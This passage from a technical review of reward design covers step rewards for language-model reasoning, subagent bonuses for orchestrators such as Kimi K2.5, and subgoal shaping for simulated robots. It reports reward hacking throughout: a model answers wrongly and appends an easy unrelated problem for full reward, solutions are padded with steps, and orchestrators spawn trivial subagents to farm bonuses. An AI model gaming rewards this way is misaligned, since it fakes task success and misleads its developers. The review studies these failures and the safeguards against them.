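Rahman and colleagues describe this growth as a problem of Selective Advantage "without step penalties", so even the best rule needed an extra safeguard against padding. They don't give a formula for the penalty or say whether the run that reached 44.0 percent used it.

Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps had the opposite effect. A correct step in a solution with K steps gets 1/K, and an incorrect one gets −1/K, so the rewards of a fully correct solution add up to 1. But the software then subtracts the average over all steps of all solutions from each step's reward. Suppose one solution has a single correct step, which gets 1, and another has ten correct steps, which get 0.1 each. The average over the eleven steps is 0.18. After subtraction, the single step has a reward of 0.82, while the ten steps have about −0.08 each, or −0.82 in total. Training therefore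 favors the one-step solution, for the same reason as in the early variant of PURE. This rule also needed a step penalty.

Rewarding the verdict alone does not encourage extra steps, but the model can still exploit it. At first, the model could write anything after its answer. It learned to answer the given problem incorrectly and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it answered 2.5 to a question whose answer was 204, added a simple matrix multiplication and received the full reward. Accuracy fell to almost zero. The model was swapping a hard subgoal for an easy one, which no rule for combining step scores would prevent. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

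### Paying for progress, or only at the end

A more direct use of the potential-based idea is to score the solution so far and reward the change in score. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) does this in a preparatory stage before ordinary training on outcomes. A judge model gives each partial solution a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with a human-written solution that the model being trained can't see. Each step after the first receives a reward of s_t − s_{t−1}, where s_t is the score after step t. The first step receives s₁ − s_T, where s_T is the score of the complete solution.

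If the scores after four steps are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the rewards for the steps are −0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. The third step gets no reward because it doesn't raise the score. The rewards for a whole solution always sum to zero, so splitting it into more steps cannot raise the total. However, the rule for the first step strangely gives a sound opening a lower reward the better the solution turns out. Xiang and colleagues chose this rule to keep the first step from dominating training, and two other ways of centring the scores gave similar results.

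Each step in this study begins at the heading mark "###". Before training, 98.3 percent of the model's solutions contained at least one mark. Afterwards, most had one or none, although the solutions had grown longer for much of the training. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to their length limit, which gave a reward of 0 to any solution longer than 16,384 tokens. When they trained without the limit, the number of marks varied much more widely and did not collapse. But that run also used a different model, so the limit may not be the whole explanation.

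A rise in the number of marks can suggest padding, but there can just as easily be padding when the number falls. The same caution applies to tool-using agents that earn rewards for milestones. In Explorer-Zero, for example, the rising count of subtasks was not enough on its own to show that the agent was farming rewards.

Another option is to score the reasoning only once, at the end. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model on 103,000 pairs of solutions, all with correct answers. A language model had ranked each pair by how well organised, sound and concise the reasoning was, so repeated or needless steps count against a solution. The combined reward is

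r = c × (0.8 + 0.2q),

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the quality score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns nothing however elegant the reasoning, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. There is no separate payment for steps, so the model gains from extra steps only if they improve the overall score.

Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that this reward preserves the best policies. The formula supports this for a model that can always answer correctly, since such a model gains nothing by answering wrongly. A model that can't may get more reward by giving up some accuracy for style. Being right 90 percent of the time with q = 0.1 gives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74, while being right 80 percent of the time with q = 0.9 gives 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.78. In their experiments, though, accuracy was about 2 to 4 points higher than with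 training on correct answers alone.

### Comparison with outcome rewards

Several of these studies compared step scores with both outcome rewards and a learned score for the whole solution. The table gives accuracy in percent. The tests differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Outcome rewards only | Learned score for the whole solution | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
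| Gao and colleagues, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 30.6 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | Not tested | 49.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 38 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics tests | 44.0 | 46.0 | 44.5 |
| Xiang and colleagues, after a second stage of outcome training | 48.2 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

The step scores in the table come from the rules that worked best, with safeguards, and they beat outcome rewards in every row. Scoring the whole solution once beat scoring its steps in two of the four studies that tested both. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the two scores came from different reward models, so that row compares the models as well as step and whole-solution scoring. In all of these experiments, the models that wrote the solutions had at most 8 billion parameters.

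Other developers have found no benefit from process rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from early 2025, listed process reward models among their failed attempts. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and colleagues in which training with a reward model only made performance worse.

Outcome rewards can also fail on problems that a model almost never solves. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles about the prices of dishes, in which each clue links two prices. Half of the puzzles lacked a necessary clue, so the right answer was "Unknown". Three small models trained only on outcomes all ended up scoring 100 percent on the unsolvable puzzles and 0 percent on the solvable ones, as they would if they always answered "Unknown". At the start, they had solved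 fewer than one in a hundred of the solvable puzzles, so there was almost no correct reasoning for training to reward.

Step rewards would be one way to give such models something to learn from, but the study used two others. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts raised overall accuracy from 50 percent to 99.3 percent for one model, and to 65.7 and 60.6 percent for the other two. Training on easier puzzles first brought two of the models to 94.1 and 97.1 percent but left the smallest at 50 percent. Both methods reward only the final answer, so a model earns no extra reward for splitting its work into more steps. However, the first method requires worked solutions, and the second requires easier problems at the right level for the model.

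## Rewards for delegating work to subagents

A language-model agent, called the *orchestrator*, can split a task and give the parts to other agents, called *subagents*, which work at the same time. The orchestrator writes the subtasks and decides how many to create, so it has the same freedom as a prover that states its own lemmas. Usually there is no equivalent of the proof assistant to check that the subtasks are needed, or that together they complete the task.

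Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator with a reward that includes a bonus for creating subagents, as described in its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Only the orchestrator learns during training, while the subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model. Moonshot froze the subagents because the final answer is weak evidence of how well any one of them did, since it can be right even if some did poorly and wrong even if some did well. Freezing also keeps the subagents from learning to hand in easy or unfinished work, so only the orchestrator can learn to farm the reward, through its choice of subtasks.

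### Paying for creation and completion

The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

Here r_perf is the outcome of the whole task, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish is the share of subagents that finish their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

Moonshot rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents to prevent *serial collapse*, in which it ends up doing everything alone. A model that has rarely delegated is likely to do it badly at first. Its early attempts then get less reward than working alone, so training on outcomes makes delegation even rarer. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, saw a similar collapse in a 4-billion-parameter model. When the model wasn't first trained on examples of delegation, it rarely produced calls that other agents could execute, and reinforcement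 learning taught it to answer in a single turn without help.

An orchestrator that earns reward for creating subagents may create many of them without meaningfully splitting the task. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "spurious parallelism", and Moonshot added r_finish to prevent it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each new subagent adds 0.02 to the reward and λ₂ is 0.2. Working alone, the orchestrator completes 60 percent of its tasks. A useful split into four subtasks raises this to 70 percent, although one of the four subagents fails to finish. Impossible and trivial subtasks leave the success rate at 60 percent.

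| Plan | Creation | Completion | Task outcome | Total at first | Total when λ₁ = λ₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four useful subtasks, three finished | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Twenty impossible subtasks | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Twenty trivial subtasks | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The completion reward makes impossible subtasks less attractive than trivial ones, but trivial ones still earn the most. Raising λ₂ can't change this, because trivial subtasks always finish and useful ones sometimes don't. The designer would have to cut the creation reward to about 0.003 per subagent to make the useful split the best plan.

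Because r_finish is the share of subtasks that finish, the orchestrator can also raise it by adding trivial subtasks. If three of four useful subtasks finish, the share is 75 percent. Adding sixteen trivial subtasks that all finish raises it to 95 percent, or 19 of 20. Language models can exploit a reward for the share of correct reasoning steps in the same way.

Another possible safeguard is to give the bonuses only when the final answer is right. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), two earlier systems tie their rewards for tool calls to the outcome of the task. In the example, the twenty trivial subtasks would still earn more than the useful split, but by a smaller margin. They would earn 0.6 × 1.60 = 0.96 on average, and the useful split would earn 0.7 × 1.23 = 0.86.

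### Phasing out the bonuses

Once both weights reach zero, only the task outcome earns reward, and the useful split is the best plan in the table. If the weights shrink together, trivial subtasks stop being the better choice when they fall below about 27 percent of their starting values.

Habits from the earlier phase may last longer. A useful split earns 0.70 at the end with or without sixteen idle subagents added. K2.5's training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so it doesn't discourage the padding if both versions succeed equally often. Something else would have to discourage it, such as a budget that the idle subagents use up.

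Gradually removing a bonus can also make an agent lose the behavior it learned from it, as happened with the exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. K2.5's published training curves show no such loss, since accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. However, the increase in parallel work could reflect better division of tasks, more unnecessary subtasks, or both.

### Counting only the longest branch

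Moonshot also limits how long an episode may take, measured in *critical steps*. An episode consists of stages, in each of which the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. The length of the episode is

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub),

where S_main is the number of steps that the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the number taken by the slowest subagent in that stage's group. This applies the minimum rule from proof search to each group, because only its longest branch counts.

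An orchestrator that does a 30-step job alone uses 30 critical steps. If it spends one step dividing the job equally among three subagents, it uses 1 + 10 = 11.

| Plan | Critical steps | Steps by all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 30 | 30 |
| Three subagents with 10 steps each | 11 | 31 |
| The same, with twenty idle subagents of one step each in the same group | 11 | 51 |
| The same, with the idle subagents in a group of their own | 13 | 52 |
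| Three subagents that repeat some of each other's work, with 15 steps each | 16 | 46 |

Idle subagents do no useful work, but they lengthen the critical path only if the orchestrator starts them in a separate stage. In its announcement of the model, Kimi notes that extra subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the critical path. That is true of the measure, but while λ₁ is above zero, the orchestrator still gets the creation reward for subtasks that don't shorten it.

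The limit does more to prevent serial collapse. With at most 20 critical steps, an orchestrator can finish the 30-step job only by splitting it. Moonshot strengthened this effect by writing training tasks, such as broad searches and large downloads, that are hard to complete one step at a time within the limits. The prompts don't include instructions to work in parallel. These tasks reward delegation through the task outcome, so they give no reward for idle subagents. With enough of them, a designer might not need to reward the creation of subagents at all, though an orchestrator that never tries a useful split would still learn nothing from them.

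### What Moonshot measured

On three tests, Moonshot compared the trained system, Agent Swarm, with K2.5 working as a single agent. BrowseComp tests web research that takes many steps of reasoning. WideSearch tests collecting many facts from different sources and is scored by item-level F1, which is high only if the agent finds most of the right items and includes few wrong ones. Moonshot designed the third test itself, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents.

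| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, item-level F1 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the speedup was larger at higher target scores.

Part of the swarm's gain in accuracy probably comes from having more context space. Each subagent works in its own context window and returns only its results, so the orchestrator's context fills up more slowly. On BrowseComp, the swarm's lead over a single agent fell from 17.8 points to 3.5 when the single agent discarded its accumulated history each time it ran out of room, which brought its score to 74.9.

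These comparisons show that delegation helped, but they don't isolate the effect of any safeguard. None of them removes the completion reward, keeps the weights constant or replaces critical steps with total steps. They also don't include a count of the subagents that did useful work, so they can't show how much spurious parallelism occurred early or late in training. According to the survey, Moonshot has disclosed too little about its data, optimiser and ablations (tests with one component removed) for others to reproduce the method.

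### Later Kimi models

Moonshot kept the approach for K2.6, which can direct up to 300 subagents through 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* attributes this to the same training method. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* lists the same three kinds of reward and describes "fake parallelism" as creating meaningless subtasks to game the metrics. For K3, released in July 2026, Kimi (2026) gives an example in which more than 20 subagents worked at once to analyze 391 gravitational-wave events, but it doesn't explain how the model learned to delegate.

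### Rewarding speed instead of numbers

The survey describes K2.5's r_parallel as a reward for speed-up over working alone, whereas Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward". These two rewards would have different effects. Working alone takes 30 steps and the three-way split takes 11, so the split is about 2.7 times as fast, with or without twenty idle subagents in the group. A reward for speed-up would therefore not increase when idle subagents are added.

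Running the job a second time without subagents, to get a baseline, takes a lot of compute. Using the ratio of total work to the longest branch in the same attempt takes less, but idle subagents inflate the total. In the example, the ratio rises from 31/11 = 2.8 to 51/11 = 4.6 when the orchestrator adds idle subagents, although the job takes just as long.

*Parason* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind for a single model that writes several branches of reasoning in parallel. Its speed term rewards a critical path that is short relative to the total number of tokens generated. Another bonus depends on the share of tokens in parallel subtask branches, and padding can raise both terms. The main term makes the reward positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, and a cap on the speed term limits how much the model can gain from padding.

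### Capping the bonus and charging for work

Yuan and colleagues reward parallel work with a bonus capped at 1. Their orchestrator, ParaManager, receives 0.5 if it makes at least 1.25 calls per round on average, and another 0.5 if it uses at least three different tools, counting other agents as tools. Making more calls than this adds nothing. A correct answer is worth 1, correct formatting up to 1, and economy up to 1. The economy reward starts to fall when an attempt uses more than 12,288 tokens or 8 units of tool cost, and reaches zero when both are at double those amounts.

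The cap removes the incentive to create dozens of subagents, but not the incentive to create a few. An attempt with one call in each of four rounds averages 1.0 calls per round, so one extra trivial call raises the average to 1.25 and earns 0.5 points. The extra call carries no penalty if the attempt stays within its budget. The bonuses are also large enough that a wrong solution that meets both thresholds earns 3 points, the same as a correct solution that makes one call at a time to a single tool.

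ParaManager averaged 70.5 percent on eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, compared with 66.5 percent when it had to make its calls one at a time. On the mathematics tests, parallel calls used 18 percent more tokens but took 20 percent less time. Training also spread the calls more evenly across the tools. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a better match between tools and subtasks, but training rewarded variety whether or not it helped. They didn't compare results with and without the parallelism bonus, so its effect is unknown.

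If the reward included a penalty for all the work done, idle subagents would lower it from the start. At 0.001 per step, the twenty idle subagents in the example would lower it by 0.02. Two papers apply this kind of penalty to delegation. *AOrchestra* (2026) weighs task success against resource use, which can include tokens, tool calls, delay or money. *COLLATOR* (2026) penalizes the tokens that worker agents use, weighted by each worker's capacity.

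A penalty on total steps doesn't encourage parallel work, though. The useful three-way split takes 31 steps in total, while working alone takes 30, so the split is penalized slightly more. A designer who wants speed has to reward or require it separately.

Tight budgets can also keep a model from using larger ones later, as Moonshot found when it trained models under rigid token limits in K2.5's general training. So it alternated between phases with and without a budget, and applied the budget only to problems the model already solved often enough. On an earlier model working alone, this approach cut output by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

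### Comparing alternative plans

*E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward for creating subtasks. Its orchestrator repeatedly sets a milestone, plans subtasks for it, and assigns them to frozen agents. To evaluate a decision, the training software returns to the point in an attempt where the orchestrator made it, has the orchestrator decide again, and reruns everything that follows. It can then compare several decisions that share the same history.

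If k of the n attempts that follow a decision succeed, the decision's performance reward is

1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2)/B(k + 1, n − k + 1),

where B is the beta function from statistics. This is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed in all n attempts. With four attempts, the reward is 0.50 for no successes, 0.78 for one, 0.92 for two and 0.996 for four. A needless subtask that doesn't change the success rate leaves the expected reward unchanged.

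A separate cost reward compares what each alternative spends from that point on. A plan with a needless subtask loses reward if the other plans achieve the same without it, but if every alternative contains the same padding, none loses reward for it. On tasks that the orchestrator always fails, the performance reward is 0.50 for every decision, whatever the number of attempts, so among valid plans only cost matters and training favours plans that fail at lower cost.

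A third reward, for "completeness", checks that a plan has the right format, contains no circular dependencies, names existing agents and runs successfully. It doesn't check that the subtasks cover the whole task, and a trivial subtask passes easily.

On seven benchmarks, Liu and colleagues scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest competing methods, and 1.16 to 1.59 times higher on a measure of efficiency. *COLLATOR* makes a narrower comparison by changing one field of the orchestrator's plan and measuring the difference in reward. Both methods approximate a reward based on usefulness, but each comparison requires more subagent runs, which may be impractical at Moonshot's scale. According to the survey, most academic methods train on attempts of 10 to 100 steps, and none of the open ones it covers reports training on attempts as long as those Moonshot describes.

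*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) rewards the orchestrator only for the final result, so its reward doesn't rise with the number of subagents. The orchestrator gives each subagent a subgoal, selected background information, a set of tools and a budget. It can still learn from individual delegations because feedback from the subagents enters training through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

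## Subgoal rewards in robots, games and control tasks

In a simulator, code can usually check exactly whether a robot has opened a drawer or reached a doorway, so completed subgoals are easier to verify than in a language model's reasoning. But a robot can end an episode by falling over, and it may practise for a long time before it first succeeds. The tests below, from 2025 and 2026, used grid worlds, text-based worlds and physics simulators, not real machines.

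### Bonuses paid once or at every step

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward code for nine grid worlds and four simulated control tasks. The model chose which subgoals to reward, and the agent trained with that code couldn't change them.

One of the grid worlds was an 8×8 version of DoorKey, the key-and-door task from the tests of exploration bonuses. In one case, the generated code gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5 percent of episodes. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these tests, walking forward forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1 and stops the step rewards.

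A one-time bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key adds at most 0.2, however long the episode lasts. The reward code can enforce this limit by keeping a record of the pickup until the episode ends. Wang and colleagues argue that rewards given at every step are more dangerous because they favour long episodes. They give examples, such as the circling agent, but no controlled comparison of the two kinds of bonus.

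Without added reward, agents solved the 8×8 task 2.3 percent of the time. With the model's first attempt at reward code they averaged 58.3 percent, though results varied greatly between runs. The average rose to 97.6 percent after up to three revisions, and was 100 percent with bonuses written by people. But in FourRooms, a navigation task, agents did best with the task reward alone, at 27.2 percent against 23.3 percent with revised code.

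The revisions relied partly on an automatic alarm for reward farming, which went off when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 percent. This catches the circling agent. But on two simulated running robots the alarm went off every time, because those tasks have no success criterion and the software recorded a success rate of zero. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

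The gains from revision are also less certain than they appear from the averages. When the model had the same detailed instructions for its first attempt as for its revisions, revising produced no statistically significant improvement in any of six combinations of model and task.

### What a potential pays when a robot falls

In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) tested several ways of rewarding subgoals in five simulated control tasks. A car, a ball and a four-legged robot called Ant had to find their way through mazes, while a one-legged Hopper and a two-legged Walker had to reach a given position. During training, a handcrafted planner supplied a list of positions to pass through. After training, the agents were given only the final goal and worked without the planner.

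One method used potential-based shaping, with the potential set to minus the number of remaining subgoals. Another, which Serris and colleagues call RS, gave a reward equal to the drop in that number, without discounting or resetting the potential to zero at the end. A third, RIS, gave no extra reward but trained the robot to act as it would if its goal were a subgoal halfway along the plan. The table shows average success rates in percent over ten runs, from the tests used to tune each method.

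| Method | Car | Ball | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final goal only | 90 | 38 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| Potential-based shaping | 40 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RS | 90 | 98 | 75 | 83 | 49 |
| RIS | 100 | 100 | 37 | 22 | 73 |

Potential-based shaping failed completely on all three of the legged robots, even though it met the theorem's conditions. In those tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls. The potential must then be zero, so a robot with five subgoals left receives a reward of 5 for falling.

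The theorem guarantees that shaping does not change the ranking of policies, so reaching the goal is still better than falling. A robot that reaches the goal also collects 5 in shaping rewards. If the goal is 100 steps away and γ is 0.99, the task reward adds 0.37, so success returns 5.37 and falling at once returns 5. Standing still gives 0.05 per step, which also adds up to 5 after discounting if the robot does it forever. But the reward for falling is immediate, while a robot that has never reached the goal has not seen the extra 0.37, and an error of 7 percent in its value estimates is enough to hide the difference.

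RS removes both rewards, so standing still earns nothing and a fall no longer cancels the remaining plan. It loses the guarantee, but it had the highest success rates on Hopper and Walker.

In an earlier study, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared ordinary and potential-based rewards for humanoid walking. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly, but they were less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. Serris and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that leaving out the discount factor can improve results.

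Ending an episode adds reward when the potential is negative and takes reward away when it is positive. Müller and Kudenko use a positive potential, so a robot that failed early would lose what it had gained. Their tests make little use of this, because every episode lasts a fixed number of steps.

### How accurate the scores have to be

Müller and Kudenko's experiments used simulated robot arms. Four tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a window, came from Meta-World, and three, such as opening a microwave, came from Franka Kitchen. A small vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, picked the image closer to the goal from each pair of camera images. A neural network learned a score from these choices, and that score became the potential, without any list of subgoals.

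They compared this with three other rewards: the task reward alone, a hand-designed reward that used the objects' exact positions, and the reward from a method called RL-VLM-F. RL-VLM-F learns a score from the same kind of image comparisons but adds the score itself to the task reward at every step.

On five tasks where the vision-language model judged images better than chance, potential-based shaping sped up learning compared with the task reward alone. RL-VLM-F did about as well on the window and microwave tasks, but on the button, stove burner and light switch tasks it interfered with learning and could lead to worse policies. These results are good evidence for the potential-based form, because the two methods used similar judgements and differed mainly in how they turned them into rewards. However, each result comes from only five runs.

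The judgements were 48 to 75 percent accurate, while always picking the same image would have scored 49.5 percent. On the drawer and door tasks, where the model did no better than that baseline, shaping still worked slightly better than the task reward alone.

To test the effect of errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. On the door task, clear gains began at 60 percent accuracy. When every answer was wrong, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than those trained on the task reward alone. They still learned to open the door and overtook the unshaped agents, possibly because even a misleading potential made them explore.

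These results fit the theorem, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same but doesn't limit how much a bad potential can slow learning. Müller and Kudenko also warn that frequent updates to the potential may hinder convergence.

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) also take their scores from a language model, but they deliberately give up the guarantee. They trained language-model agents in two simulated text-based worlds, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). For each task, a model reads one successful expert attempt and writes an ordered list of milestones with rising scores. In one example, finding a cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. The list then stays fixed, so the agent can't add milestones.

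The same model, without further training, then reads what the agent has done and matches it to a milestone on the ladder. It chose the right milestone 87 percent of the time in ALFWorld and 70 percent in ScienceWorld, compared with 20 and 15 percent for random guessing.

The reward for each action is γΦ(x′) − Φ(x), where x and x′ are the agent's history before and after the action. But the method discounts future rewards by a smaller factor, γρ, where ρ is 0.95 (with γ = 0.99, γρ is 0.9405). The potentials therefore no longer cancel, and the return is higher when the agent makes progress early and keeps it. The potential is 1 at the end of a successful episode and stays at its last score at the end of a failed one, so it isn't reset to zero in either case.

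This lets the agent farm a small amount of reward. Picking up the cup raises the potential from 0.10 to 0.25 and gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.1475. Putting it down again gives −0.151, which is discounted to −0.142 because it comes one step later. The round trip therefore yields about 0.005, while two idle steps would yield −0.002. But holding the cup yields more than repeatedly picking it up and putting it down, and finishing the task yields 10, so the agent has little reason to farm.

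The best policy is more likely to change in long tasks. The agent may take at most 30 actions, and success on the last one is worth only 10 × 0.9405²⁹ = 1.69 when discounted to the first. Potentials along the way can be worth up to 0.86, so an agent might accept a lower chance of finishing in exchange for faster early progress.

The table compares the method with training on outcomes alone, in percent of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

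| Agent | ALFWorld, outcomes only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcomes only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The potentials helped in all six cases. However, outcome training gave every action in an attempt the same credit, while the new method credited each action separately. Zhao and colleagues also used only one value of ρ. The intermediate potentials would have cancelled with ρ = 1, so a run with that value would have shown whether giving up the guarantee helped.

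### When the potential follows the current subgoal

A fixed ladder covers the whole task. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, instead have a language model write a list of subgoals and score progress towards the current one. The potential Φ(s, g) rises from 0 to 1 as the agent gets closer to completing subgoal g, and each step pays

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

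They state that any bounded score leaves the best policies unchanged, however wrong it is. But their proof overlooks what happens when the subgoal changes. The step that completes g pays γΦ(s′, g), and the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′), where g′ is the new subgoal. The two don't cancel, and the agent keeps

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)].

If the completed subgoal scores 1, the new one scores 0 and γ is 0.99, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.99. It gets such a bonus for every completed subgoal, so it gains reward by completing trivial ones.

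Using the new subgoal in the arrival term, as in γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation. Completing a subgoal would then reduce the agent's reward, because the score drops from nearly 1 to 0. The designer could avoid this by adding the number of completed subgoals to the score and setting the total to zero when the episode ends.

The language model's plans suggest that the leftover bonus could matter. For 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds, the plans averaged 8 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in handwritten plans. Some were instructions such as turning left to face a wall. If the software counted these as complete, the agent could receive a reward of up to 0.99 for each.

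The proof also requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a three-state task in which the agent earns 1 by moving forward twice, with γ = 0.9. The best policy was the same under all four potentials they tried, but they let the final state keep its potential. If that potential were −2 and the others zero, finishing would return 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72. Moving forward once, going back and repeating this forever would return −0.47, so the agent would do better never to finish. The language model's scores can't be negative, so the practical danger is that an agent keeps a high score after an episode ends in failure.

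The only training experiment can't show whether shaping helps, because Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off to save computing time. In a 6×6 version of DoorKey, the agent with a language-model planner succeeded in 9 percent of episodes and an ordinary agent in 28 percent, with only three short runs each. The software used keywords for actions such as picking up an object to recognise completed subgoals, but the model's plans didn't match them, so no subgoal was ever marked as complete.

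### Counting each subgoal until it is reached

Serris and colleagues' method, LG-AC, gives a reward of 1 when the robot first reaches each subgoal in the plan, including the final goal, and then removes that subgoal from the list.

The value of a state now depends on which subgoals remain, so a learned value function would need a list of varying length as its input. Serris and colleagues avoid this by giving each subgoal its own value. Let G be the set of remaining subgoals and h the final goal. Then

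V(s, G, h) = Σ v(s, g, h), summed over the subgoals g in G,

where v(s, g, h) is the expected discounted reward for reaching g for the first time while the robot is heading for h. It counts nothing after the robot reaches g or the episode ends. The formula is exact because whether a subgoal still counts depends only on whether the robot has already reached that subgoal, and because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The network therefore needs only the state, one subgoal and the final goal as input.

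LG-AC succeeded 99 percent of the time on average in the car and ball tasks. It came close behind RS on Hopper and Walker, and it was one of the two best methods on Ant, where RS did worse. It had the highest average success rate across all five tasks. It needs more computation because each training example involves 2.4 to 5.1 subgoals on average. To make the comparison fair, Serris and colleagues tuned the amount of data per update for the other methods.

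RIS shows why a robot must prepare for later subgoals while it approaches the next one. The subgoals specify only a position, so the Hopper robot can reach a nearby subgoal by jumping at it and then falling over. LG-AC avoids this because a bad landing lowers the values of later subgoals.

Rewarding each subgoal only once limits repetition, but it doesn't ensure that finishing the plan earns the highest return. Suppose the plan has five subgoals, each worth a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reckless robot reaches a subgoal every 10 steps and falls after the fourth, for a return of 0.904 + 0.818 + 0.740 + 0.669 = 3.13. A careful robot takes 20 steps per subgoal and reaches all five, for a return of 2.85. If only the final goal earned reward, the careful robot would get 0.37 and the reckless one nothing.

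The rule would also be easy to exploit if the robot wrote the plan. Every subgoal adds to the sum, and a target at the robot's current position adds 1 after the robot stands still for one step. A planner rewarded by this sum could add such targets without limit, as a prover can with trivial lemmas. The handcrafted planner was not rewarded this way. Serris and colleagues suggest learning the planner together with the robot's policy as a next step, and the choice of reward for the planner would then be important.

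### Targets that an agent sets for itself

In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the agent chooses its own subgoals. A high-level policy, often called the manager, sets a target, and a low-level policy, the worker, earns reward for reaching it. The simplest degenerate subgoal is a target the worker has already reached, since the worker then earns full reward for doing nothing.

Whether a manager gains from setting empty targets depends on its reward. If it receives only the task reward, an empty target just delays that reward. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a manager that chooses a new target every 10 steps would lose 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent of its return, for each empty target. If it also received a share of the worker's reward, it could collect that share by setting targets that are already reached. If it has never received any task reward, it has no return to lose, so nothing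 discourages empty targets.

*Options* can degenerate in a different way. An option is a low-level policy, such as "walk to the door", with its own rule for when to stop. If the manager can choose again without penalty whenever an option stops, stopping never lowers the value of the manager's best choice, because the manager can pick the same option again. Training therefore tends to produce options that stop after one step, which leaves the manager choosing every action and removes the benefit of having options.

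In 2018, Harb and colleagues introduced a remedy called a *deliberation cost*, a penalty for each switch between options. Suppose continuing the current option is worth 0.70 and the best alternative is worth 0.72. Without a penalty the manager switches, but a penalty of 0.03 lowers the value of switching to 0.69, so it continues. The penalty works like the discount applied when a prover opens an extra lemma. If it is too high, the agent may keep to one option for the whole episode, which is no more useful than switching at every step.

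### Essential subgoals that earn nothing

Giving no reward for subgoals removes every incentive to farm them, but it can cause problems. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) shows this in a cooperative grid world where coloured lasers block the way to the exits. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Agents earn 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit and lose 1 for dying. They earn nothing for getting past a laser, although they must do so to finish.

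Molinghen and Lenaerts define such situations using a graph of the task, in which points are states and arrows are actions. A bottleneck is a smallest set of arrows whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal. It has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of its arrows gives more reward than an ordinary step.

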